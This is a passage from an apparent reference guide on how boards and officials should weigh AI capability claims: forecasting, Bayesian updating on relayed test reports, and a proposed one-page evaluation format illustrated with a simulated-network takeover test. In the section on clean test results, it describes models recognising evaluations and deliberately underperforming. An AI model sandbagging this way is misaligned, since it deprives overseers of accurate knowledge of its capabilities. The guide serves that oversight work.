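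For benchmark scores and other technical milestones, the forecasting record justifies giving more weight to the early end of a panel's range. The laboratory trial shows why the same correction shouldn't be applied to forecasts of what people can do with AI in the physical world. But that trial is only one case, so it doesn't justify a standard correction towards slower progress either.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two of his own, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. An overseer who then corrected his forecasts further might have overshot. It is safer to ask panel members how their last few forecasts turned out and whether they have already adjusted for the results.

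Organisers can avoid some errors by running the latest models on the relevant test just before collecting forecasts and showing everyone the results, so that nobody predicts for 2030 something a model can already do. Feedback helps too. After Parry and colleagues told forecasters the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak converged, though the median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

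AI systems may soon offer a cheap second panel. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' results by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched that benchmark, as de Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. But Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in live competition over the summer by a margin too small to be significant.

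A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the best ten, so selecting by performance seems to matter for AIs as well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and these were the most useful kind in the biological-risk study. For now, an AI panel is better used to check the human panel than to replace it.

### Belief and plausibility

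Some experts think people shouldn't be asked for a probability when almost nobody knows anything. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two numbers instead. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

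Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or 17%. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If you guess that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three sides you haven't seen, and it would disappear if you looked at them.

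A single probability doesn't show how much evidence an expert thinks there is. Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to one. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first thinks there is a good deal of evidence, most of it reassuring, while the second thinks there is hardly any. A rating of analytic confidence would also show this difference.

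The two numbers could also show where a disagreement lies. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups. The worried group's arguments suggest that it did see more evidence for catastrophe.

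The method is weakest when combining judgements from several experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. The combined figure depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on which rule the analyst uses to handle conflict.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
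| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's, which removes the conflict and rescales the rest | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's, which counts the conflict as ignorance | 3% | 32% |

The first row is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the other two, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and contradict each other with a weight of 0.29. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, while Yager's leaves it at 0.03. An adviser could therefore report a belief of 3% or 32% from the same two starting figures. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. Both Dempster's and Yager's rules treat the experts' evidence as independent, so neither suits experts who have read the same papers.

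A probability range can convey much of the same information in terms most officials already know. For the die, the same two numbers become "between 17% and 67%, depending on the hidden sides". Belief and plausibility are harder to explain because they don't always behave like the ends of a range once an analyst has combined conflicting expert judgements. Plausibility is also easy to misread. The expert with almost no evidence would report a plausibility of 99.7%, which a hurried minister could take as near certainty.

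Probabilities are also easier to check afterwards, because an overseer can measure an adviser's calibration. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility may prove less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, but argues that their main purpose is to make the discussion clearer. Belief and plausibility are most useful for this when policymakers ask the two questions Lohn wants to add: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? An overseer can ask every panel member both questions and still ask for a probability range, which is easier to combine and score.

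## How far to change an estimate after a secondhand report

An overseer may start with a panel's estimate and then hear that somebody has run a test. The overseer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this news should change the estimate. The calculation needs figures for how reliable the test is and how reliably people relay its results. These are often rough guesses, but even rough guesses show which mistakes are large enough to matter.

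### A report straight from the testers

Suppose a bank's board wants to know whether a new AI model can find serious, unknown flaws in the kind of payment software the bank uses. Before hearing of any test, the board puts the chance at 10%. Testers then try the model on similar software and report that it found such flaws.

The testers could be wrong, for example if the model had read about the flaw online instead of discovering it. Suppose they would report success 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 90/10 = 9.

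Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 9, so the new estimate is 50%.

The report raises the directors' estimate only to 50%, even though the test is right nine times in ten, because they started at 10%. If ten of 100 claims like this one were true, the testers would report success for nine of the ten true claims and nine of the 90 false ones, so half of their reported successes would be false alarms. If the directors had started at 50%, the same report would have raised their estimate to 90%.

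### What each intermediary does to the estimate

Directors usually hear about a test from someone else. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin studied how courts should weigh testimony and traced many earlier errors to failing to distinguish an event from a witness's report of it. The bank's directors have to distinguish what the model can do, what the testers found, and what the risk officer tells the board the testers found.

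Suppose the risk officer relays the finding faithfully 85% of the time and otherwise, perhaps because of a muddled summary, says yes or no with equal probability. If the claim is true, the chance that the officer says yes is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.84. If it is false, the chance is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.16. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 5.25, and the estimate falls from 50% to 37%. A second, equally reliable intermediary lowers the ratio to 3.7 and the estimate to 29%.

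| Intermediaries | Chance of hearing yes if the claim is true | Chance of hearing yes if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.25 | 37% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 1.4 | 13% |

The estimate never falls below the original 10%, however long the chain, because a garbled yes is still weak evidence for the claim. A director who ignores all hearsay would stay at 10% after two intermediaries, when 29% is the better estimate.

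Real intermediaries often err in one direction. If the risk officer said yes whenever they failed to relay the finding faithfully, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.9 and the estimate would be 30%. If they said no in those cases instead, a yes would keep the full ratio of 9, because the officer would never say yes unless the testers had. Schum and Martin reached a similar result for witnesses who testify against their own preferences. They also showed that testimony from a poor observer who is reluctant to testify can be as strong evidence as testimony from a sharp observer who is eager to.

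### Two reports of one test

Now the bank's technology chief also tells the board that the model succeeded. If both executives are accurately relaying the same test, the second report adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 50%. Directors who treat the reports as independent will multiply the odds by 9 twice, get 81 to 9, and arrive at an estimate of 90%. A third report treated the same way would raise it to 99%. American intelligence agencies made this mistake when they counted one defector's story about Iraqi weapons plants as several.

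A second account of the same test can still help if the first may be garbled. If each executive is 85% faithful and makes mistakes independently, a yes from both makes it more likely that the testers really did report success, and the estimate rises from 37% to 49%. (Multiplying 5.25 by itself would wrongly give 75%.) Accounts from more executives can bring the estimate closer to 50% but never above it, because 50% is what the directors would believe if they had read the test report themselves. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived general formulas for several unreliable sources reporting on one event, including sources that contradict each other.

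Separate tests can also share causes of error. Suppose a second team runs an equally reliable test and also reports success. If the two teams' errors are unrelated, 90% is now the right estimate. But both teams may have used practice programs whose flaws had leaked online. If a shared cause like this accounts for half of each team's false alarms, the estimate should be only 63%. A director can ask the second team, "If the first team was wrong, would the same thing have misled you?"

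### When testers find nothing

A year later the board hears about a stronger model and starts from a 30% chance that it has the ability. This time the testers would find the ability 60% of the time if the model had it, and would never report it if the model didn't. They find nothing. That result had a 40% chance if the model has the ability and a 100% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4. Odds of 3 to 7 become 1.2 to 7, or about a 15% chance.

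The estimate has halved to 15%, which is still far from showing that the model can't do the task. How far it falls depends mostly on how often the testers would detect an ability the model has. A 90% detection rate would have brought the estimate down to 4%, while a 30% rate would have left it at 23%. Hearing the clean result from the risk officer, who is 85% faithful, leaves the estimate at 16% instead of 15%, because the test's misses had already made the result weak evidence.

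Testers can miss an ability because of weak capability elicitation, a small computing budget or too few attempts. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts designed to heighten this awareness made models underperform more, except in coding, where some models wrote that they would hold back but then produced correct code. The exception is mildly reassuring for a bank worried about software flaws. But researchers deliberately provoked this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary tests. Holding back is also hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, underperformance is measured against a model's true capability, which testers may not know.

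Repeated clean results are also much less informative if the model can recognise tests. If each test independently had a 40% chance of missing the ability, five clean results in a row would cut the 30% estimate to 0.4%. But suppose 15 of those 40 percentage points come from the chance that a capable model recognises this kind of test and holds back every time. Five clean results would then leave the estimate at 6%, and a hundred more would barely lower it. The board would learn more from a different kind of test, or from a team that checks the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back.

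### How people change their minds in practice

Few people do this arithmetic in their heads. According to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book based on articles written for CIA analysts, people who receive information of doubtful accuracy tend to accept or reject it completely and then forget the doubt. Psychologists call this the "best guess" strategy, after *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973). More recently, *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil) reported the same habit in eight studies, in which people treated uncertain information as either true or false when they drew further conclusions from it.

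Suppose an adviser is 75% sure that a model can find flaws in the bank's software, and thinks that if it can, there is a 75% chance that criminals will try it. Someone using the best-guess strategy would treat the ability as certain and report a 75% chance of an attempt. In a similar example, Heuer multiplies the two figures and gets 56%. That is right only if criminals would never try a model that can't find flaws. If there is a 25% chance that they would, the total is 63%.

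The shortcut causes larger errors in longer chains. In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) gave 18 American soldiers 24 problems about identifying an enemy division. Some clues concerned the division itself, while others concerned a battalion or a company and so required one or two extra steps of reasoning. The more steps there were, the more the soldiers' estimates exceeded what the evidence justified.

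In another experiment, 21 people gave odds after receiving reports from sources whose reliability they knew. Their odds were generally too low for reliable sources and too high for the least reliable ones. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, reports the same pattern in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. If boards behave this way, they will react too much to a rumour that has passed through five people and too little to a careful test whose results they read themselves.

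People weigh evidence more consistently when they judge one step at a time. Schum and Martin had 20 people weigh the evidence in 12 court cases. When the participants judged each witness as a whole, they often counted overlapping testimony twice. In 57 of 120 chances to weigh a witness who contradicted an earlier one, they gave the second witness no weight or treated the two as agreeing. But when the same people estimated each link in the reasoning in those 57 instances, and the researchers combined the estimates with a formula, the results reflected the contradiction. The step-by-step judgements were not necessarily more accurate, since nobody knew the right answers.

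Johnson and Halpin found some evidence that a computer can help people combine probabilities. In a war game with a series of 50 messages, intelligence officers who used a computer tended to identify the enemy's plan earlier than those who didn't. But the researchers had given the officers with computers some of the intermediate probabilities, which may explain part of the advantage. A board can divide the work the same way, with people estimating the individual probabilities and a small spreadsheet multiplying them.

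### Policymakers and margins of error

The best evidence on officials comes from development aid. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government officials, many of them the sort who brief more senior decision makers. The rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks.

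Participants, including officials and researchers, estimated how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to the possible results. They then saw results from two imaginary studies, sometimes shown with narrow or wide confidence intervals, and estimated again. Before seeing the studies, the officials expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they knew less about such programmes.

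Good news tended to move people more than bad news. On a scale where 0% means keeping the old estimate and 100% means adopting the new figure, good news moved them 17 percentage points further in one analysis and 8 points further in a stricter one, though the 8-point difference could have been chance. It isn't obvious what counts as good news about AI. A minister who has promised growth from AI may welcome a finding of high capability, while one who has just approved a model's release may not.

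People also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. This evidence is weaker, since only one of three tests on the whole group was statistically significant. Participants did notice uncertainty at least when they divided real money in a separate exercise, where wide intervals led them to give 8.4 percentage points less to a programme and 5.7 points more to further research.

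In a simulation of someone who reads six studies, the two biases together made the programme look 9% more effective than the evidence justified and made the person's 95% range 31% too narrow. The researchers' biases appeared similar to the officials' in the study, so technical training may not offer much protection.

Participants took better account of an estimate's precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. A briefing on a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts should therefore include those two numbers, even if it also gives the interval.

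### When to act

An estimate alone doesn't tell the board what to do. A precaution is worth its cost when

probability × avoidable loss > cost of acting

The avoidable loss is the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Suppose that if the model can find these flaws, the bank faces a 20% chance of an attack costing £400 million, and an emergency software review would prevent half of such attacks. The avoidable loss is then 0.20 × £400 million × 0.50 = £40 million. If the review costs £6 million, the board should order it if the claim has more than a 6/40, or 15%, chance of being true.

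After hearing about the test through two intermediaries, the directors think there is a 29% chance that the claim is true. They should pay for the review even though they think the claim is probably false, because 29% of £40 million is nearly £12 million, which is more than the review costs. If the review cost £16 million, the threshold would be 40%, and a yes relayed through two intermediaries would not be enough to justify it.

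Some directors who mix up the two questions will refuse a cheap precaution because nobody has proved the claim, while others will pay for the precaution and then talk as if the claim had been proved. The minutes should record both the 29% and the decision, so that a later reader doesn't take the spending as evidence of what the model can do.

The same arithmetic gives the value of checking the original source. Suppose the review costs £16 million and the board has heard a yes through two intermediaries. If the directors read the test report, there is about a 58% chance that it confirms the yes. Their estimate would then rise to 50%, and on average the review would save £4 million more than it costs. If the testers reported no success, the estimate would drop to about 1%. Reading the report takes an afternoon and is worth about £2.3 million on average (0.58 × £4 million).

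The rule is much less helpful for extreme risks. If the avoidable loss is thousands of lives, a burdensome precaution may be worth taking at a probability of 0.1% but not at 0.01%, and no overseer can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The precaution may also do harm, for instance by keeping a useful model from hospitals, and that harm counts against taking it. An overseer can look for measures worth taking at either probability, or ones that are easy to reverse once better evidence arrives.

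### Where the numbers come from

The starting estimate can come from an expert panel or from how often similar claims have proved true. The directors should write it down before they read the new report. If they choose it afterwards, the report will probably influence it, and they will count the same evidence twice.

Only the testers can say much about the test's reliability. A board can ask them to run it on models they know have the ability and on models they know lack it. For a new kind of test, they may have too few such models, in which case reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

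Someone can estimate how faithful an intermediary is by comparing their past briefings with the sources. The share of briefings that match will be higher than the faithfulness figure used in the formula, because a person who answers at random is right half the time. An intermediary who is 85% faithful will match the source in about 37 of 40 briefings. One who matches it in 34 of 40 is about 70% faithful, though 40 briefings are too few to measure this precisely.

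The table shows how the 37% estimate, after one intermediary, changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Value in the example | Less favourable value | More favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% | 5%: estimate falls to 22% | 20%: estimate rises to 57% |
| Chance of a reported success if the claim is true | 90% | 80%: falls to 34% | 99%: rises to 39% |
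| Chance of a reported success if it is false | 10% | 20%: falls to 28% | 1%: rises to 53% |
| Faithfulness of the intermediary | 85% | 70%: falls to 28% | 95%: rises to 45% |

The starting estimate matters most, and the test's success rate when the claim is true hardly matters. Directors who want to challenge a positive report should therefore ask about false alarms. But even a nearly perfect test can't make up for careless relaying of its result. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, directors who read the test report themselves could give the claim a 91% probability, while those who heard about it from the risk officer should give it only 53%.

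Every estimate in the table is above the 15% threshold for the £6 million review, so that review is worth buying even if any one input is wrong. If all four inputs took their less favourable values at once, the estimate would be 11% and the review would not quite be worth buying. The decision on the £16 million review is less clear, because its 40% threshold falls in the middle of the range. Before deciding on that review, the board should try to improve the inputs, starting with the test report itself.

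## A one-page report format that keeps the uncertainty

To judge how far a test result should change its estimate, a board needs to know how many attempts the testers made and what made the test easier or harder than real life. The British ministers' letter about Mythos contained neither, although AISI had published both two days earlier. A standard page that stays attached to the claim could carry these facts to the overseer.

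Existing guidance mostly covers how to run a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union produced for outside evaluators, explicitly excludes how to interpret the results. The format below is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has adopted it or tested it as a whole, though many of its twelve fields draw on existing standards.

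### Writing the claim as one conditional sentence

The page starts with the claim, written as one sentence that includes its conditions. The AI Security Institute gave a good example when it explained its time horizons for cyber tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task in the institute's own set-up, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, "so long as they are similar" to the ones in its test suite.

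AISI's original sentence is only 42 words long, but it gives the model, the computing budget, the success rate and the kind of task, and makes clear that the 16 minutes are a person's time, not the model's. Anyone who shortens the sentence has to cut these details deliberately, whereas a caveat in the next paragraph is lost if someone copies only the first paragraph.

The sentence does omit the date and whether the token limit makes the model look better or worse. AISI explains elsewhere in the post that results under the limit understate what models can do, and that without the limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The format therefore has separate fields for the date and for whether the result is a floor, a ceiling or a best estimate.

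### How to fill in the harder fields

The testers should fill in everything about the test. Whoever advises the overseer should add what the result means for the decision, and anyone who later rewrites the claim should log their changes.

The result needs its counts, an interval and a note of what the interval covers. NIST's *New Report*, which the American standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the larger population is wider because it also allows for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general. The interval of 7–65% for Mythos's 3 successes in 10 covers only repeated attempts on one simulated network. AISI had two such networks,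 far too few for an interval that covers company networks in general.

The same result can be a lower bound for one setup and an upper bound for another. Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit, so 30% is probably a lower bound for that network. If AISI had added a security team and kept the same budget, the model would almost certainly have done no better, so 30% is also a rough upper bound for the defended version.

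A condition belongs in the "repeat with the claim" field if learning it could change what a likely reader does. Three conditions is a sensible limit, since people will drop a long list when they repeat the claim. The writer marks each one "up" or "down" to show whether it should raise or lower a reader's estimate.

The expiry date applies to what readers infer from this result about the best models. Mythos's takeover of this network in 3 of 10 attempts will remain a fact, but it will soon be a poor guide to what leading models can do. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that a leading model can handle grows by about 56% in three months (2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.56) and more than doubles in six. Three months is therefore a reasonable limit, or less if someone tests a newer version sooner.

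The log records what each intermediary dropped, added or reworded. For instance, Airbus Protect (2026) described AISI's evaluation as the first to test Mythos rigorously against "real-world cyber capabilities", so its log entry would read "simulation became real-world; inflates". Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* kept the 3 in 10 figure and warned that the test environment also mattered, so its entry would be much milder.

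### The page filled in for Mythos

An adviser could have written this page on April 22, 2026, using the AI Security Institute's April 13 post and the letters from the ministers and Ofcom.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In AISI's test, Claude Mythos Preview, told to attack and given access to a simulated company network with no defenders, took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. |
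| Model version and date | Claude Mythos Preview, checkpoint not stated. Results published April 13, 2026. |
| Who tested and who paid | AISI, a British government institute, with access from Anthropic. The post doesn't specify who paid for the computing. |
| Attempts, budget and tools | 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Network access given. Software around the model not described. |
| Result | 3 takeovers in 10 (30%; 95% interval 7–65%, for this network only). On average, 22 of 32 steps. Did not complete a second network. |
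| Floor, ceiling or best estimate | Floor for this network, since scores were still rising at the token limit. Rough ceiling for the same network with defenders, at the same budget. |
| Repeat with the claim | Testers gave the model its way in (down). Nobody was defending the network (down). More tokens would probably have raised the score (up). |
| Inference for the decision | *Should companies fix basic security now?* Chance that an attacker with a way in and ten tries could take over a weakly defended company network: 60–90%. Confidence: moderate. Chance for a well-defended bank: 5–60%. Confidence: low. |
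| Sources and overlaps | One test by one team. The ministers' and Ofcom's letters rely on it and add no published test results. |
| Dissent | None in AISI's post. The letters disagree on the size of the advance ("substantially" and "incrementally"). |
| Expiry | July 13, 2026, or when anyone tests a newer version or a defended network. |
| Log of changes | April 15, Kendall and Jarvis: dropped every score and condition; "step up" became "substantially more capable"; added a four-month doubling time. April 21, Ofcom: dropped every score and condition; added "a clear escalation". |

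The two ranges in the inference field are illustrative, and a real adviser would get them from the testers or an expert panel. For AISI's own network, the interval of 7–65% per attempt implies that the chance of at least one takeover in ten independent tries is between about 50% and nearly 100%. Real companies differ from the simulation, so the example range stops at 90%. The range for the bank is much wider because AISI had not tested a defended network.

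The page would have expired after a month, when AISI published results for a newer checkpoint on May 13 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). A page with only the July date would have stayed in circulation for two months after a better result came out.

A minister with no time for the page could get two sentences:

> Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, after testers had given it access and with nobody defending the network. It would probably have done better with more computing power. An attacker using the model, with a way in and ten tries, would have an estimated 60–90% chance of taking over a weakly defended company's network. This estimate rests on one test, and nobody has tried the model against a security team.

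This version keeps all three conditions. It replaces "moderate confidence" with the reason for it, because a busy reader could easily read "moderate" as describing the odds. The person who fills in the page should also write these two sentences, so that nobody further along the chain has to condense the page again.

### What existing formats contribute

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for testers. It sets out 28 criteria, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting benchmark tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Many cover technical details such as the model version, elicitation methods and number of runs. Others are less common in AI reports. Developers should describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and reveal how long staff had to interpret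 results before release. The proposed page takes its dissent field from STREAM.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three company reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were met by none. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation or specific conditions that would overturn its conclusions. The Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any single test.

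Some of the omitted details would have changed what readers concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, using a version with one correct option per question. When the test's makers ran their harder version, which requires every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An overseer who read only OpenAI's report would have missed an improvement in a dangerous area.

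All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed, so low marks were to be expected. The reviewers did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They also chose companies that were relatively open at the time, so other developers' reports were probably worse.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that assembles a record from already published results. The researchers applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

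These percentages describe what 30 organisations contributed to one collection and may not hold for AI testing as a whole. They still suggest that an overseer who hears a benchmark score is usually relying on a single organisation's report, which is why the page has a field for sources and overlaps. Evaluation Cards also make scores easier to trace. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on a benchmark called MATH can be traced to one subset of a 500-question version. The software displays the same record differently for researchers and for policy readers, much as the proposed page comes with a two-sentence version.

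Canada's guidance is closest to the proposed page in what it asks for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the country's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. The page's field on who tested and who paid comes from this guidance.

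NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft, AI 800-2, written mainly for technical staff. Its section on analysing and reporting results includes advice on making "qualified claims". Princeton researchers supported that advice in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but warned against presenting a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily.

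The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticized the draft for neglecting nontechnical readers and giving no guidance on when to repeat an evaluation. The group promotes outside certification of AI systems, so it has a reason to want more testing, but the Mythos page's early expiry supports its point about repeat tests. As of early December, NIST's news on AI evaluation listed no final version of AI 800-2. NIST's newest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers trials of how much AI helps people and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

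Many panels that write medical treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for a risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished. The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment, so it can strongly recommend one on weak evidence, for example when patients would probably die without it.

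The confidence ratings for Mythos work the same way, starting at high for a direct, repeated test. The evidence about weakly defended companies comes from a simulation, so it is somewhat indirect, and the rating drops one step to moderate. The wide interval doesn't lower it again, because companies should fix their basic security whether the true rate is 7% or 65%. For a well-defended bank, the evidence is so indirect that the rating drops two steps, to low. Advisers might still disagree about how many steps to lower a rating, so each should write down the reason. The reason also helps an overseer decide what to test next, unlike a confidence rating alone or a pair of numbers for belief and plausibility.

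### Which fields have evidence behind them

Experiments support only a few of the fields directly. The others rest on case histories, on evidence that a problem exists, or on reasoning.

| Field | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range in the inference | Several experiments found that readers understood likelihood words better with numbers beside them | Whether ministers and directors respond like the public |
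| Counts in the result | Aid officials and researchers took better account of precision when they saw the sample size | Whether the same holds for AI tests |
| Conditions to repeat, and the log | Experiments and the Mythos letters show that people drop details | Whether a label or a log stops them |
| Sources and overlaps | People in an experiment often counted overlapping testimony twice | Whether naming the overlap prevents it |
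| Who tested and who paid | Company-funded drug studies reached fewer unfavourable conclusions | Whether readers adjust by the right amount |
| Dissent | The Challenger and Iraq investigations found that objections had not reached senior people | Whether a written field gets objections to them |
| Version, attempts, budget and tools | Scores change when these change | Whether nonexperts can use the information |
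| Conditional sentence, floor or ceiling, separate confidence, expiry date | Reasoning and individual cases | Nearly everything |

### Busy readers, secrets and box-ticking

Busy readers skip caveats. In one of the experiments on likelihood words, fewer than half of the people given a link to the official scale clicked on it. The format therefore puts the main conditions inside the claim and repeats them in the two-sentence version. This makes the claim longer, and a minister's office may still shorten it to "AI can take over company networks". The log can't prevent that, but it would show the minister who made the cut, and staff who know this may be more careful.

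Security limits what a report can disclose more in some fields than in others. AISI could publish its counts, its token limit and the lack of defenders without helping anyone attack a network, but publishing an example question from a test on biological weapons might be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as AISI, and include a statement from that body. ISED similarly suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers.

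The page can follow both suggestions if a writer who leaves something out enters "withheld", the reason, and the name of whoever has checked it. An empty field would look like an oversight. The overseer still has to trust the body that checked. When the mere fact that a model can do something is sensitive, the whole page should stay confidential, with every field filled in for the few people who see it.

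Box-ticking is harder to prevent. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage people to game them. A column in Corporate Compliance Insights says that a passing test score can create the wrong kind of confidence. It discusses a NIST draft that cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same could happen to a reporting form. STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a useless test could earn full marks.

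Overseers can reduce the temptation to fill fields with vague answers by not scoring pages on completeness and by accepting "not known" as an answer. The Mythos page has several "not known" entries, and the one about the checkpoint turned out to matter a great deal because the partners already had a stronger version. An overseer can also pick one field at random and ask to see the evidence behind it. Writers who expect this have less reason to be vague.

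Twelve fields also take time to fill in. Reuel and colleagues note that earlier forms that evaluators had to complete by hand have not come into wide use. Software could copy the model version, budget and scores from a developer's files, leaving people to write the inference and the dissent. A shared format may also save work. In a draft on AI documentation, NIST reports that many stakeholders, most notably in industry, expect standard practices to make documents quicker to write and read. Still, an overseer should probably require the page only for claims that could change an expensive or dangerous decision.

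### An experiment that would test the format

Researchers could test the format with chains of three people. The first person reads a full AI evaluation and writes a briefing. The second condenses the briefing for a minister. The third reads the condensed version, estimates what the model can do and makes a decision. Officials and company staff would be the best participants.

The researchers would randomly assign each chain to an ordinary briefing, a page of plain prose with an instruction to keep the conditions, or the proposed format. They would include the plain page because a simple instruction might be enough. Such an instruction did reduce distortion by AI summarisers.

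Half of the evaluations should have conditions that made the test easier than real life, and half should have conditions that held the score down. People from the same background would read the full evaluations, question a tester and make their own estimates. The main measure would be how close the last reader's estimate in each chain came to theirs. If the format merely made readers more sceptical, their estimates would be closer on the first half and further away on the second.

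The researchers should also ask the last readers simple factual questions, such as whether anyone was defending the network. Suppose 40% answer correctly after an ordinary briefing and 65% after one in the proposed format. The experiment would then need about 60 chains for each kind of briefing, or 540 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cheaper pilot could replace the first two people in each chain with AI models, since officials already use them to condense reports.

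If the format beat the plain page, further trials could remove one field at a time to find out which fields help. If the plain page did just as well, overseers should use the plain page, because it is easier to write.

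## Checking reports independently and scoring them afterwards

Even a carefully completed one-page report contains only what its writers knew and chose to include. When a lot depends on a claim, an overseer can examine the evidence directly rather than through the reporting chain, and later record whether the claim proved true.

### Five ways around the reporting chain

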